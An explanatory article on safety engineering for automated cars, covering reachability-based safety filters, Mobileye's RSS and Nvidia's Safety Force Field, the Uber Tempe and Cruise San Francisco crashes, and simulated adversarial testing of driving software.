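On a dry road, grip limits a car travelling at 10 metres per second to a turning radius of no less than about 12.5 metres. Half the car's width plus half the pedestrian's gives an ℓ of about 1.15 metres. If the pedestrian runs at 4 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1.0 metre, so the chauffeur eventually hits the pedestrian. At 5 metres per second, the right-hand side is 1.6 metres, so the pedestrian can sidestep the car every time it comes round.

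Even the faster pedestrian can't escape from every starting position. If the game begins with the chauffeur's car a metre away and heading straight for the pedestrian, running speed hardly matters. On the road, the automated car takes the pedestrian's role and the other driver is the chauffeur. A planner that prepares for an attacker therefore needs a map of the positions from which the automated car can't escape.

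### States with no escape

Engineers call this map a backward reachable set. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the states from which the car can't prevent a collision if the other driver makes the worst possible moves. A state includes speeds and headings as well as positions.

To compute the set, the software starts with every state in which the two vehicles are touching and works backwards in small time steps. It adds a state if, for every action the car could take, the other driver could respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this until it has covered the chosen period, such as the next second.

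A wall is the simplest example because it doesn't move. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (45 mph). At that speed, a car 24 metres from the wall can no longer avoid hitting it by braking.

If the obstacle is a car in front, the worst it can do is brake as hard as possible. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the lead car can brake at 8 metres per second squared while the car behind can brake at only 4. Ignoring reaction time, the lead car stops in 25 metres and the car behind in 50, so the set includes every gap shorter than 25 metres.

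For movement in two dimensions, the software computes a value for every state *x*:

V(x) = max over the car's actions, min over the other driver's actions, of the smallest distance between them

The distance is zero or negative when the vehicles overlap. The backward reachable set contains the states where V is zero or negative. In all other states, V measures how much room the car would still have after the worst attack.

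The calculation requires a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues described two vehicles with five numbers: two for their relative position, one for the difference in heading and two for their speeds. Computing the values on a grid of about 41 million points took three hours, although the car can then look them up while driving. Adding another vehicle to the same grid, with its own position, heading and speed, would multiply the number of points by about five million.

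Researchers therefore usually compute the set for two vehicles and apply it to each nearby vehicle separately. This is practical, but it can miss cases where avoiding one car puts the automated car in the path of another. In *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder*, Bansal, Chen and Tomlin (2017) dealt with the same growth in computation for groups of drones by ranking the drones so that each has to plan only around those above it, but road traffic has no such ranking.

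### Filtering the planner's commands

A safety filter is software that checks the planner's commands and changes them when necessary to keep the car out of the backward reachable set. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) recommends such filters for learned controllers, which often have few formal guarantees. Waymo's separate check on proposed paths does a similar job.

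The simplest filter lets the planner drive until the car reaches the edge of the set, then takes over and makes the best escape manoeuvre. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that the filter waits because a controller taken directly from the reachability calculation is too cautious. Such a controller never lets V fall, but ordinary driving constantly uses up spare room. However, waiting until the last moment can cause a violent swerve.

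A smoother filter limits how fast V can fall:

dV/dt ≥ −k × V

If V is measured in metres and k is 1 per second, a car with 10 metres of spare room may lose that room at no more than 10 metres per second, and a car with 1 metre left at no more than 1 metre per second. V can therefore approach zero but never reach it. At each step, the filter assumes the other driver will take the worst possible action, then chooses the steering and braking closest to the planner's request that still satisfy the limit.

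*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) reports experiments in which a human-driven car swerved directly in front of a robot car as the two wove past each other. The robot car completed the manoeuvre fairly smoothly when a filter changed its planner's commands as little as possible. It swerved more violently and left the road when the filter instead took over from the planner at the last moment. The paper acknowledges that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. Its follow-up, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), leaves encounters between more than two road users to future work.

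DualShield, a more recent design, uses V twice, first to steer the planner towards safer paths and then to filter its commands. Yang and colleagues tested it in 100 simulated U-turns across the path of two other cars, which might give way, ignore the turning car or accelerate to block it.

| Planner | Completed the turn | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of planner as DualShield, with only a penalty for getting close | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
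| Conventional planner with fixed distance limits | 0% | 0% | – |
| Planner based on random variations, with a switching filter | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |

The conventional planner never hit anything, but it never completed the turn either, so collision rate alone is a poor measure of performance. DualShield took only 0.4 seconds longer per turn than the planner that collided in a tenth of the trials. DualShield also changed the planning, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

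The attackers were also fairly limited in how they could move. They could turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, compared with 60 for the automated car, and the hostile ones only accelerated. The reachability calculation covered the next second. Planning took 0.78 seconds per step on average, but each step covered only 0.1 seconds of driving, so the software would have to be much faster in a real car. If no command satisfies the limits for every nearby vehicle, the filter relaxes those limits and the guarantee no longer holds.

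*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (September 2026) covers machines that switch between modes of operation. Its filter works with any driving policy and can block an unsafe switch as well as an unsafe steering command. The paper also computes states from which a machine has a guaranteed way to both stay safe and reach its goal. This rules out plans like the conventional planner's, which stay safe only by never finishing the turn.

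### Why a full-time attacker closes the road

An ordinary two-lane road shows the trouble with planning for an attacker at every moment. Two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, approach each other at 20 metres per second in lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart. They will pass with 1.7 metres between their sides.

Suppose the oncoming driver now swerves towards the automated car, accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared. The automated car takes half a second to react and then steers away equally hard. By then the sideways gap between the cars has shrunk by about 0.6 metres, and it continues to shrink at 2.5 metres per second. It closes 0.93 seconds after the swerve began, and in that time the cars get about 37 metres closer along the road. A driver who swerves from 37 metres away will therefore hit the automated car, and braking makes almost no difference.

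Every car that meets oncoming traffic on this road goes through states like these. If a car's filter had to avoid them, the car would have to leave the road whenever someone came the other way, and an attacker could still drive at it on the verge.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with others in front, behind and on both sides. If they all close in, the car has nowhere to go. According to the paper, the only way to rule this out would be to stay in the parking lot. A planner for public roads therefore has to assume either that other drivers' hostility is brief or that their movements stay within reasonable limits.

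### Hostile for a second or two

*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) took the first approach. Its planner models the other driver as hostile at first and then normal. The idea comes from defensive driving, and the hostile period represents the other driver being briefly distracted.

The planner gives the imagined driver a cost to minimize. During the hostile period, the cost grows with the square of the distance between the cars, so the driver tries to get closer. Afterwards, the cost penalizes coming closer than a set minimum distance. The planner then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no road user can lower its cost by changing only its own plan.

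In a simulation with an oncoming car on a straight road, the researchers planned 15 seconds ahead and tried hostile periods of 0, 2.5 and 5 seconds. With no hostile period, the automated car hardly left its line, because its plan assumed the other driver would swerve if necessary. With a 5-second hostile period, the automated car moved outwards early, and a small change of course was enough to keep the other driver from reaching it before the period ended.

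These plans took less than half a second to compute. Each time the car replans, the hostile period starts again from the current moment, so the car is always ready for an attack that begins now and lasts for a limited time.

*Back to the Future* (Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) makes the attacker more dangerous. The attacker also wins by forcing the car off the road or by making a collision inevitable, even if the cars touch only after the hostile period ends. In a simulation with an oncoming car, the automated car escaped when the hostility lasted 1 second, but a collision was unavoidable when it lasted 2 seconds.

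That limit applies only to their road and starting positions. In the two-lane calculation above, 0.93 seconds of hostility was enough because the attacker began at the worst distance. Anthony and colleagues also let the planner control both cars once the hostile period ended, which assumes that the other driver immediately cooperates perfectly. A real driver who looks up from a phone needs time to react, so the car could probably survive less hostility than the simulation suggests. But a distracted driver usually drifts rather than aiming at the car, so planning for one second of deliberate attack may protect against several seconds of distraction.

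Both methods are fast because they look for a solution near an initial guess instead of checking every state. They can therefore miss a better attack, so an escape in the simulation doesn't prove that the car would always escape.

Designers still have to choose the length of the hostile period. Chiu and colleagues suggest the longest one that keeps changes to the car's normal plan small enough. That keeps the ride efficient, but the resulting level of caution doesn't depend on how long drivers actually look away. Their proposals for future work are more promising. The planner could assume a longer hostile period for a driver who is already behaving erratically, or put the period later in the plan when the car approaches a junction where someone might run a red light.

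### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, took the other approach in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes that other drivers can make mistakes at any time, but limits how extreme those mistakes can be. The limits are meant to express the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

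RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting from behind gives a minimum following distance:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + a_accel × ρ)² / (2 × a_own) − v_f² / (2 × a_lead)

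Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. During the response time, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a_accel. After that it brakes at a_own or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than a_lead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. At full acceleration, the rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 metres per second, then takes another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the rear car must stay 40.4 metres behind, or about two seconds.

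If the lead car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the minimum following distance would rise to 65.4 metres, or 3.3 seconds. With cars 4.5 metres long, a full lane would carry about 1,030 cars an hour instead of 1,600. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject limits that are too cautious.

A short proof shows that a rear car following the rule will never hit the car in front unless the front car brakes harder than the limit or reverses. While the gap exceeds the minimum, the rear car can drive as it likes. When the gap falls to the minimum, it may respond as the formula allows and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula sets the minimum just long enough for the car to do this without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap falls to the minimum.

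RSS takes far less computation than computing a reachable set, because the car works out a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving machines, to prove that RSS is safe and optimal along the direction of travel.

RSS also makes two-way roads usable. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Oncoming cars can therefore pass if they keep enough space to the side. If each driver might drift towards the other at 0.2 metres per second squared for half a second and then correct at 0.8, the cars would need a sideways gap of only about 6 centimetres, plus a small margin for wobbling. The attacker in the earlier calculation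 accelerated sideways 25 times as hard as these drifting drivers.

Under RSS, two cars heading towards each other in the same lane must both brake, and the one going the wrong way is expected to brake harder. If the car going the right way brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 4, with the other figures unchanged, they must begin braking when they are about 149 metres apart.

The same 2026 paper applies RSS to cars that run some of their driving software on remote computers. Any network delay adds to the response time. In the following example, an extra 0.3 seconds would lengthen the minimum distance from 40.4 to 50 metres.

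### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia, the chip company, developed a similar model, described in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019). Every road user has a "safety procedure", which for a car usually means braking firmly while holding its course. The space a road user would occupy at each moment of this procedure until it stops is its "claimed set". Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

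Keeping the same speed is better than braking for the car in front, so it may continue and only the car behind has to brake. Nvidia therefore doesn't need a separate rule for following another car.

With the braking figures from the RSS example, the claimed sets begin to overlap when the gap is 25 metres. The backward reachable set gives the same distance, which is 15.4 metres less than the RSS minimum because the RSS formula includes response time. Nvidia lets each manufacturer add a margin for its own car's delay, so a regulator comparing the two models would have to check whether the distances include that margin.

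The models differ more when a car changes lanes in slow, dense traffic. Nistér and colleagues argue that a driver pushing diagonally into a queue has to enter another car's path before being fully ahead of that car. A model that measures lengthwise and sideways distances separately, and requires at least one to be safe at all times, would forbid this. Nvidia's model calculates both directions together, so it can allow the move.

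Nvidia also separates avoiding collisions from deciding who has priority. The car must still brake for a cyclist who fails to yield or a pedestrian who steps out against a red signal. With this separation, a mistake about a traffic light can't switch off collision avoidance. But a car can satisfy the Safety Force Field while blocking a junction, so it needs another layer of software for the rules of the road.

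### Who decides what is reasonable

Both models' results depend on the limits they assume. *VLM-CASE* (2026) objects that designers usually fix these limits in advance, although grip and braking vary with the conditions. If rain halved both cars' braking in the following example, the minimum distance would rise from 40.4 to 70.5 metres. A car still using the dry figures would then be about 30 metres too close, and one that always used the wet figures would leave about 30 metres more than it needed on a dry day. The paper also cites studies in which limits based on average human driving were too lax for bad conditions and might be inefficient in good ones.

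Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They allow different limits for wet, icy and dry roads, and want regulators to help choose them. *VLM-CASE* would adjust the limits as the car drives, with help from a vision-language model that assesses the surroundings. This could work well, but the proof would then hold only if the model's assessment was correct, since a mistake about ice would put the wrong limits into the formula.

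Standard 2846 from IEEE (2022), an engineering association, lists the minimum set of these assumptions that designers must consider in common situations, including following another vehicle, passing someone in the next lane and approaching a junction with a blocked view. Behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate. For each situation, the standard specifies which movements need limits, such as a lead car's braking or a pedestrian's speed, but doesn't set their values.

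Estimates of how fast a pedestrian can move vary widely. A review by the same group found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 metres per second in one source and a maximum running speed of 12.4 in others. Someone standing 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the lower speed and a quarter of a second at the higher one. A car that assumed the higher speed for everyone on the pavement would have to drive very slowly through towns, but assuming the lower speed would not account for someone running for a bus.

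Regulators had set only a few such limits at the time of this IEEE overview. German rules let designers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using 10 instead of 8 in the RSS example raises the minimum distance to 45.4 metres.

Designers can also base limits on how people behave. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive limits from the behaviour of other road users in driving scenarios. IEEE (2024) issued separate guidance on choosing values for a given situation, updating them as that situation changes and checking that they work. In May 2026 the working group published an amendment covering more situations and road users, according to IEEE (2026). The group's eight voting members include Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye or Tesla.

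This makes the choice of limits more systematic, but somebody still has to decide how rare a movement must be before the car can ignore it. Other planners require much the same judgement about risk and delay. With RSS, though, a regulator can read the result as a handful of numbers and ask for different ones, which is much harder with a learned policy.

### When an assumption fails

A driver in front can brake harder than the limit RSS assumes, or stop almost instantly by hitting something. The RSS proof then no longer applies, but the rear car may still avoid a crash because the formula combines several cautious assumptions. In the example, the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only half the rate of the car in front. If it instead held its speed during that time and then braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop in 35 metres, so it would avoid even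 a car that stopped instantly 40.4 metres ahead.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a system for generating difficult test situations, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It calculates a second distance for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. For two identical cars at the same speed, that distance is zero. Real cars need a gap somewhere between the two distances, so a gap shorter than the RSS minimum is a reason to slow down but doesn't mean a crash is inevitable.

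A failure of perception is more serious. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS can't guarantee that a car will avoid a vehicle its sensors haven't detected. The IEEE standard also excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope, according to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*.

Nistér and colleagues partly allow for such errors. Their calculations use the edge of the uncertainty range, for example by assuming that an obstacle is at the nearest plausible point. For outright misses, they suggest running the calculation on three or more independent perception systems and allowing only the actions that a majority permit. With three systems, this protects against one missing a pedestrian, but if two miss the same pedestrian, they outvote the third.

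Where the car's view is blocked, Nvidia's model adds phantoms, which are imaginary people or vehicles, wherever real ones could reasonably be expected. Whether the car slows enough as it passes a stopped bus depends on how fast its designers think someone could step out from in front of the bus.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but a car that follows it perfectly can still be in crashes that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no car can avoid every crash on a road it shares with people. They also want the car to be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Critics can fairly object that an injured person is no better off because the car wasn't to blame.

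Another driver might create a danger by cutting in 12 metres ahead of the automated car at a steady 10 metres per second while the automated car is doing 20. The automated car closes 5 metres of the gap during its half-second response. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum in the earlier example, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 6.6 metres per second, or 15 mph. If it brakes at 8 instead, it misses by less than a metre.

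The fifth RSS rule answers much of this objection by requiring the car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Nvidia's refusal to make exceptions for right of way has a similar purpose. But a rule that applies once a crash is close does little to keep the car out of danger. A gap of 41 metres satisfies the RSS following rule whether the driver in front is paying attention or looking at a phone.

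A risk calculation can tell these cases apart and choose a longer gap behind the distracted driver. Designers can therefore use RSS or a safety filter to set the minimum and let the planner choose the safest sensible action above it. The planner's probabilities will sometimes be wrong, and the minimum limits the danger from those errors. It can't catch every error, because the filter relies on the same sensors and on its own assumptions.

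Being hit from behind shows most clearly why the minimum isn't enough. RSS makes the car behind responsible for keeping its distance and doesn't require the one in front to do anything about a tailgater. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making the front car speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, but left this out because it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead. With both duties, the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computing and a different kind of proof. A planner that counts the tailgater's likely injuries can still leave a longer gap in front so that the car rarely needs to brake hard.

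## Finding dangerous situations by attack, and changing the car to meet them

Risk calculations and safety filters protect people only from the dangers that designers have allowed for. When the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018, its software had been tracking her for more than five seconds and no sensor had failed. But the designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers look for missing cases like this by analysing the design on paper and running a simulated attacker against it.

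### Listing what could go wrong

Car makers have long used a standard called ISO 26262 to analyse faults, such as a failed brake sensor. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera can miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a supervising driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate tampering.

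ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the designers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Designers must fix each known hazard or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown hazards, although no search can prove that none are left.

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes systems-theoretic process analysis, which is one way to search for dangerous situations on paper. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls the car, including the software, any human supervisor and the company's remote staff, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and then what could cause that.

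| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The car doesn't brake for someone crossing away from a crosswalk |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The car pulls over with a person underneath it |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car detects an emergency but waits a second before braking |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brake when a van briefly hides a pedestrian |

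The first three examples come from the Tempe crash and a later crash in San Francisco, and they are easy to list in hindsight. The method doesn't guarantee that analysts will think of a person under the car, but it does make them ask when it would be dangerous to pull over, even though pulling over sounds safe.

Analysts can treat deliberate provocation in the same way. A pedestrian might step out as a joke to make the car stop, a driver might brake sharply in front of it, or someone might put a traffic cone on its bonnet. The analysts have to decide how the car should respond and check whether that response, such as swerving into a cycle lane, could hurt somebody else.

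### The pedestrian Uber's software did not expect

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

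Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object. It predicted her path from what objects of the new class usually do. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

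The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to steer around her. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

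Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had immediately braked that hard, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her.

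People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there and elsewhere without using crosswalks. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber used motorized dummies to train them for this. But Uber had not programmed its software to predict that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

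The operator's distraction was also foreseeable. In the ten months or so before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the videos. Uber had also reduced the protection against software mistakes. It cut the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the two radar systems.

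### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned an investigation and later released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

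The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her in the next lane. It carried her forward and threw her into the Cruise car's path. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car began braking half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably would not have avoided this collision. It also said that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But by Exponent's timings, the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before reaching her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the car had about two seconds after the Nissan hit her to request braking and still avoid her.

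The software had correctly identified the woman and the Nissan and predicted their paths. It checked those paths against the car's own, but did not check whether the Nissan might hit her. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph, before braking. A planner that slowed down whenever somebody was hit in the next lane would probably have stopped in time.

The dragging was much more clearly avoidable. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. Its software was then designed to keep it there or make it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, how severe the collision was and which part of the car was involved. Because the software had the woman's position wrong, it classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

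The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a system fault.

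Exponent found that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A corrected map might have prevented this dragging, but the rule was dangerous because it let the car move before anyone knew where the injured person was. Staying still after any contact with a person would block a lane for longer, but avoiding a second injury is well worth the delay.

NHTSA (2023) lists 950 units in the resulting software recall. Cruise told the agency that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that a similar collision that risked serious injury could have happened as often as once every 10 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet could drive for years without one, but Waymo's 200 million driverless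 miles to date would include about 20.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to a safety analysis of the crash (Koopman, 2024).

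### Searching with a simulated attacker

Hazard analysis finds only the dangers people can imagine, and ordinary road testing rarely produces an emergency. In an automated search, a simulated driver or pedestrian called the "attacker" learns to make the tested car fail.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, write the general aim as finding the scenario settings θ that maximize

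E[g(F(x))], with each scenario x drawn from p_θ

Here F(x) is what the tested car does in scenario x, and g measures how dangerous the result is. The settings might include where a pedestrian starts, how fast the pedestrian runs and how another car changes lanes. To keep the attack believable, designers can subtract a penalty:

E[g(F(x)) − λ × c(x)]

The penalty c(x) grows as the attacker's behaviour becomes less plausible, for instance when a car accelerates too hard or a pedestrian changes direction impossibly fast. The constant λ sets the weight of plausibility relative to danger.

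The simplest version of g is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. That can make the search slow, because if the first thousand attacks all miss, they all score 0, however close they came. Many designers therefore also reward near misses, often using the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If one attack reduces the time to collision to four seconds and another reduces it to one, the search can build on the second.

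A typical search repeats these steps:

1. The software sets up an ordinary scene and chooses the attacker's behaviour.
2. The tested car drives through the scene, reacting as it would on the road.
3. The software scores the danger and subtracts any penalty for implausible behaviour.
4. It adjusts the attacker to raise the score, and runs the scene again.
5. It saves the failures, with enough detail for engineers to reproduce them.

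The attacker should react to the tested car. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, point out that a car can escape a scripted attack by moving away. Their attacker replans as the tested car moves, while obeying traffic rules. When the attacker is close enough, it uses pursuit-evasion theory to find a move that should cause a collision whatever the tested car does. When it is further away, it predicts where the tested car is going and heads there.

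In simulations on a straight, multi-lane road, the tested cars typically avoided collisions if they drove conservatively or swerved harder than the attacker's model predicted. The first result is good evidence for defensive driving, because the attacker could adapt to the extra space and still failed. The second is less reassuring, because a violent swerve on a busy road can put the car in someone else's path.

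### Measuring how often attacks would happen

A search can find many crashes without showing whether the car is safe, because dangers arise far more often in the search than in real traffic. Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun, Xintao Yan and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it was likely to cause a crash. They then gave each crash less weight in proportion to how much more likely the test had made it.

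With n test drives, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where crashᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the probability of those events in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in normally happens on one drive in 100,000, and the test makes it happen on one in 10. Each resulting crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test drives produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate is two per million drives. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million drives to produce the same 20 crashes.

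Learning when to attack is difficult because almost every moment of a drive is harmless, so little of the training data is useful. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the data and connected the critical ones, which is why they call the method "dense". They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated traffic to what its software perceived. Their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

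The estimate still depends on knowing how often people make each dangerous move in normal traffic. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as modelled, the true crash rate from cut-ins will be ten times the estimate. The weighting also can't correct for dangers the simulator never produces, such as a woman thrown from another car's bonnet.

### Attacks written by a language model

Newer systems try to widen the range of attacks. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which uses a large language model to invent the main threat. The model starts from a short description of an ordinary scene and draws on 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 common types of pre-crash situation. It might add a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked truck, and then write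 the code to simulate this.

ScenGE next adds ten background vehicles and picks the four with the most influence on the scene. It adjusts their paths to crowd the tested car and block its view of the pedestrian, while penalizing jerky movement. The pedestrian may be easy to avoid when no other cars are nearby, but much harder to avoid when one is in the next lane.

The researchers ran 800 attacks against each of three cars trained by reinforcement learning. The cars collided in 82% of the attacks, compared with 75% for the best earlier method and 40% to 49% for four others. Adjusting six background vehicles instead of four reduced the collision rate to 78%. The researchers suspect that the extra vehicles got in each other's way and that their odd behaviour made the tested car drive more cautiously.

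They also recreated two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, running each 15 times. The vehicle failed to react in time to the emerging pedestrian in 11 runs, and failed to change its path for a fast-approaching scooter in 9. This shows that at least some of the failures were not quirks of the simulator. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the simulated scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.8 out of 5 on average. But a plausible scene can still be so rare, or so hard to avoid, that it should have little influence on how a car drives.

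The attacks had a much smaller effect on LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on ordinary routes to 80.4 under the full attack. Scores and collision rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the collision rate reached 82% partly because the cars in that test were weak.

### When the attacker is too hostile

An attacker that gets a reward only for collisions will learn to ram the car. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a lane-changing test. The tested car moved into the next lane at 20 metres per second while the attacker approached from behind at 20 to 30. A simple attacker that scored +1 for a collision and −1 otherwise caused 1,392 collisions in 1,600 tests. In many of them, it started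 far behind and accelerated hard to hit a car that should have been able to change lanes safely.

Their alternative was a driver who wants to go fast and avoid collisions, but misjudges the risk. The driver replaces a true probability p with

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

When η is 1, the driver judges the probability correctly. At lower values, the driver underestimates likely events. A 90% chance of a collision feels like about 87% when η is 0.9 and 59% when η is 0.5.

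With η at 0.1, this attacker caused 323 collisions, mostly from starting positions where the researchers considered a collision reasonable. A designer could learn more from these collisions than from the more numerous rammings, because they come from a mistake that real drivers make. But 0.1 is an extreme setting. It turns a 90% chance of a collision into about 0.3%, which describes somebody who hardly notices the danger. Designers would need to fit η to the behaviour of real drivers before using it to judge how common such collisions are.

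Unavoidable attacks are another problem. If a pedestrian appears 3 metres ahead, a car with the same reaction time and braking as in the stopped-bus example can stop in time only if it is going 9 mph or less. A policy trained on this attack beside every parked car will learn to drive very slowly.

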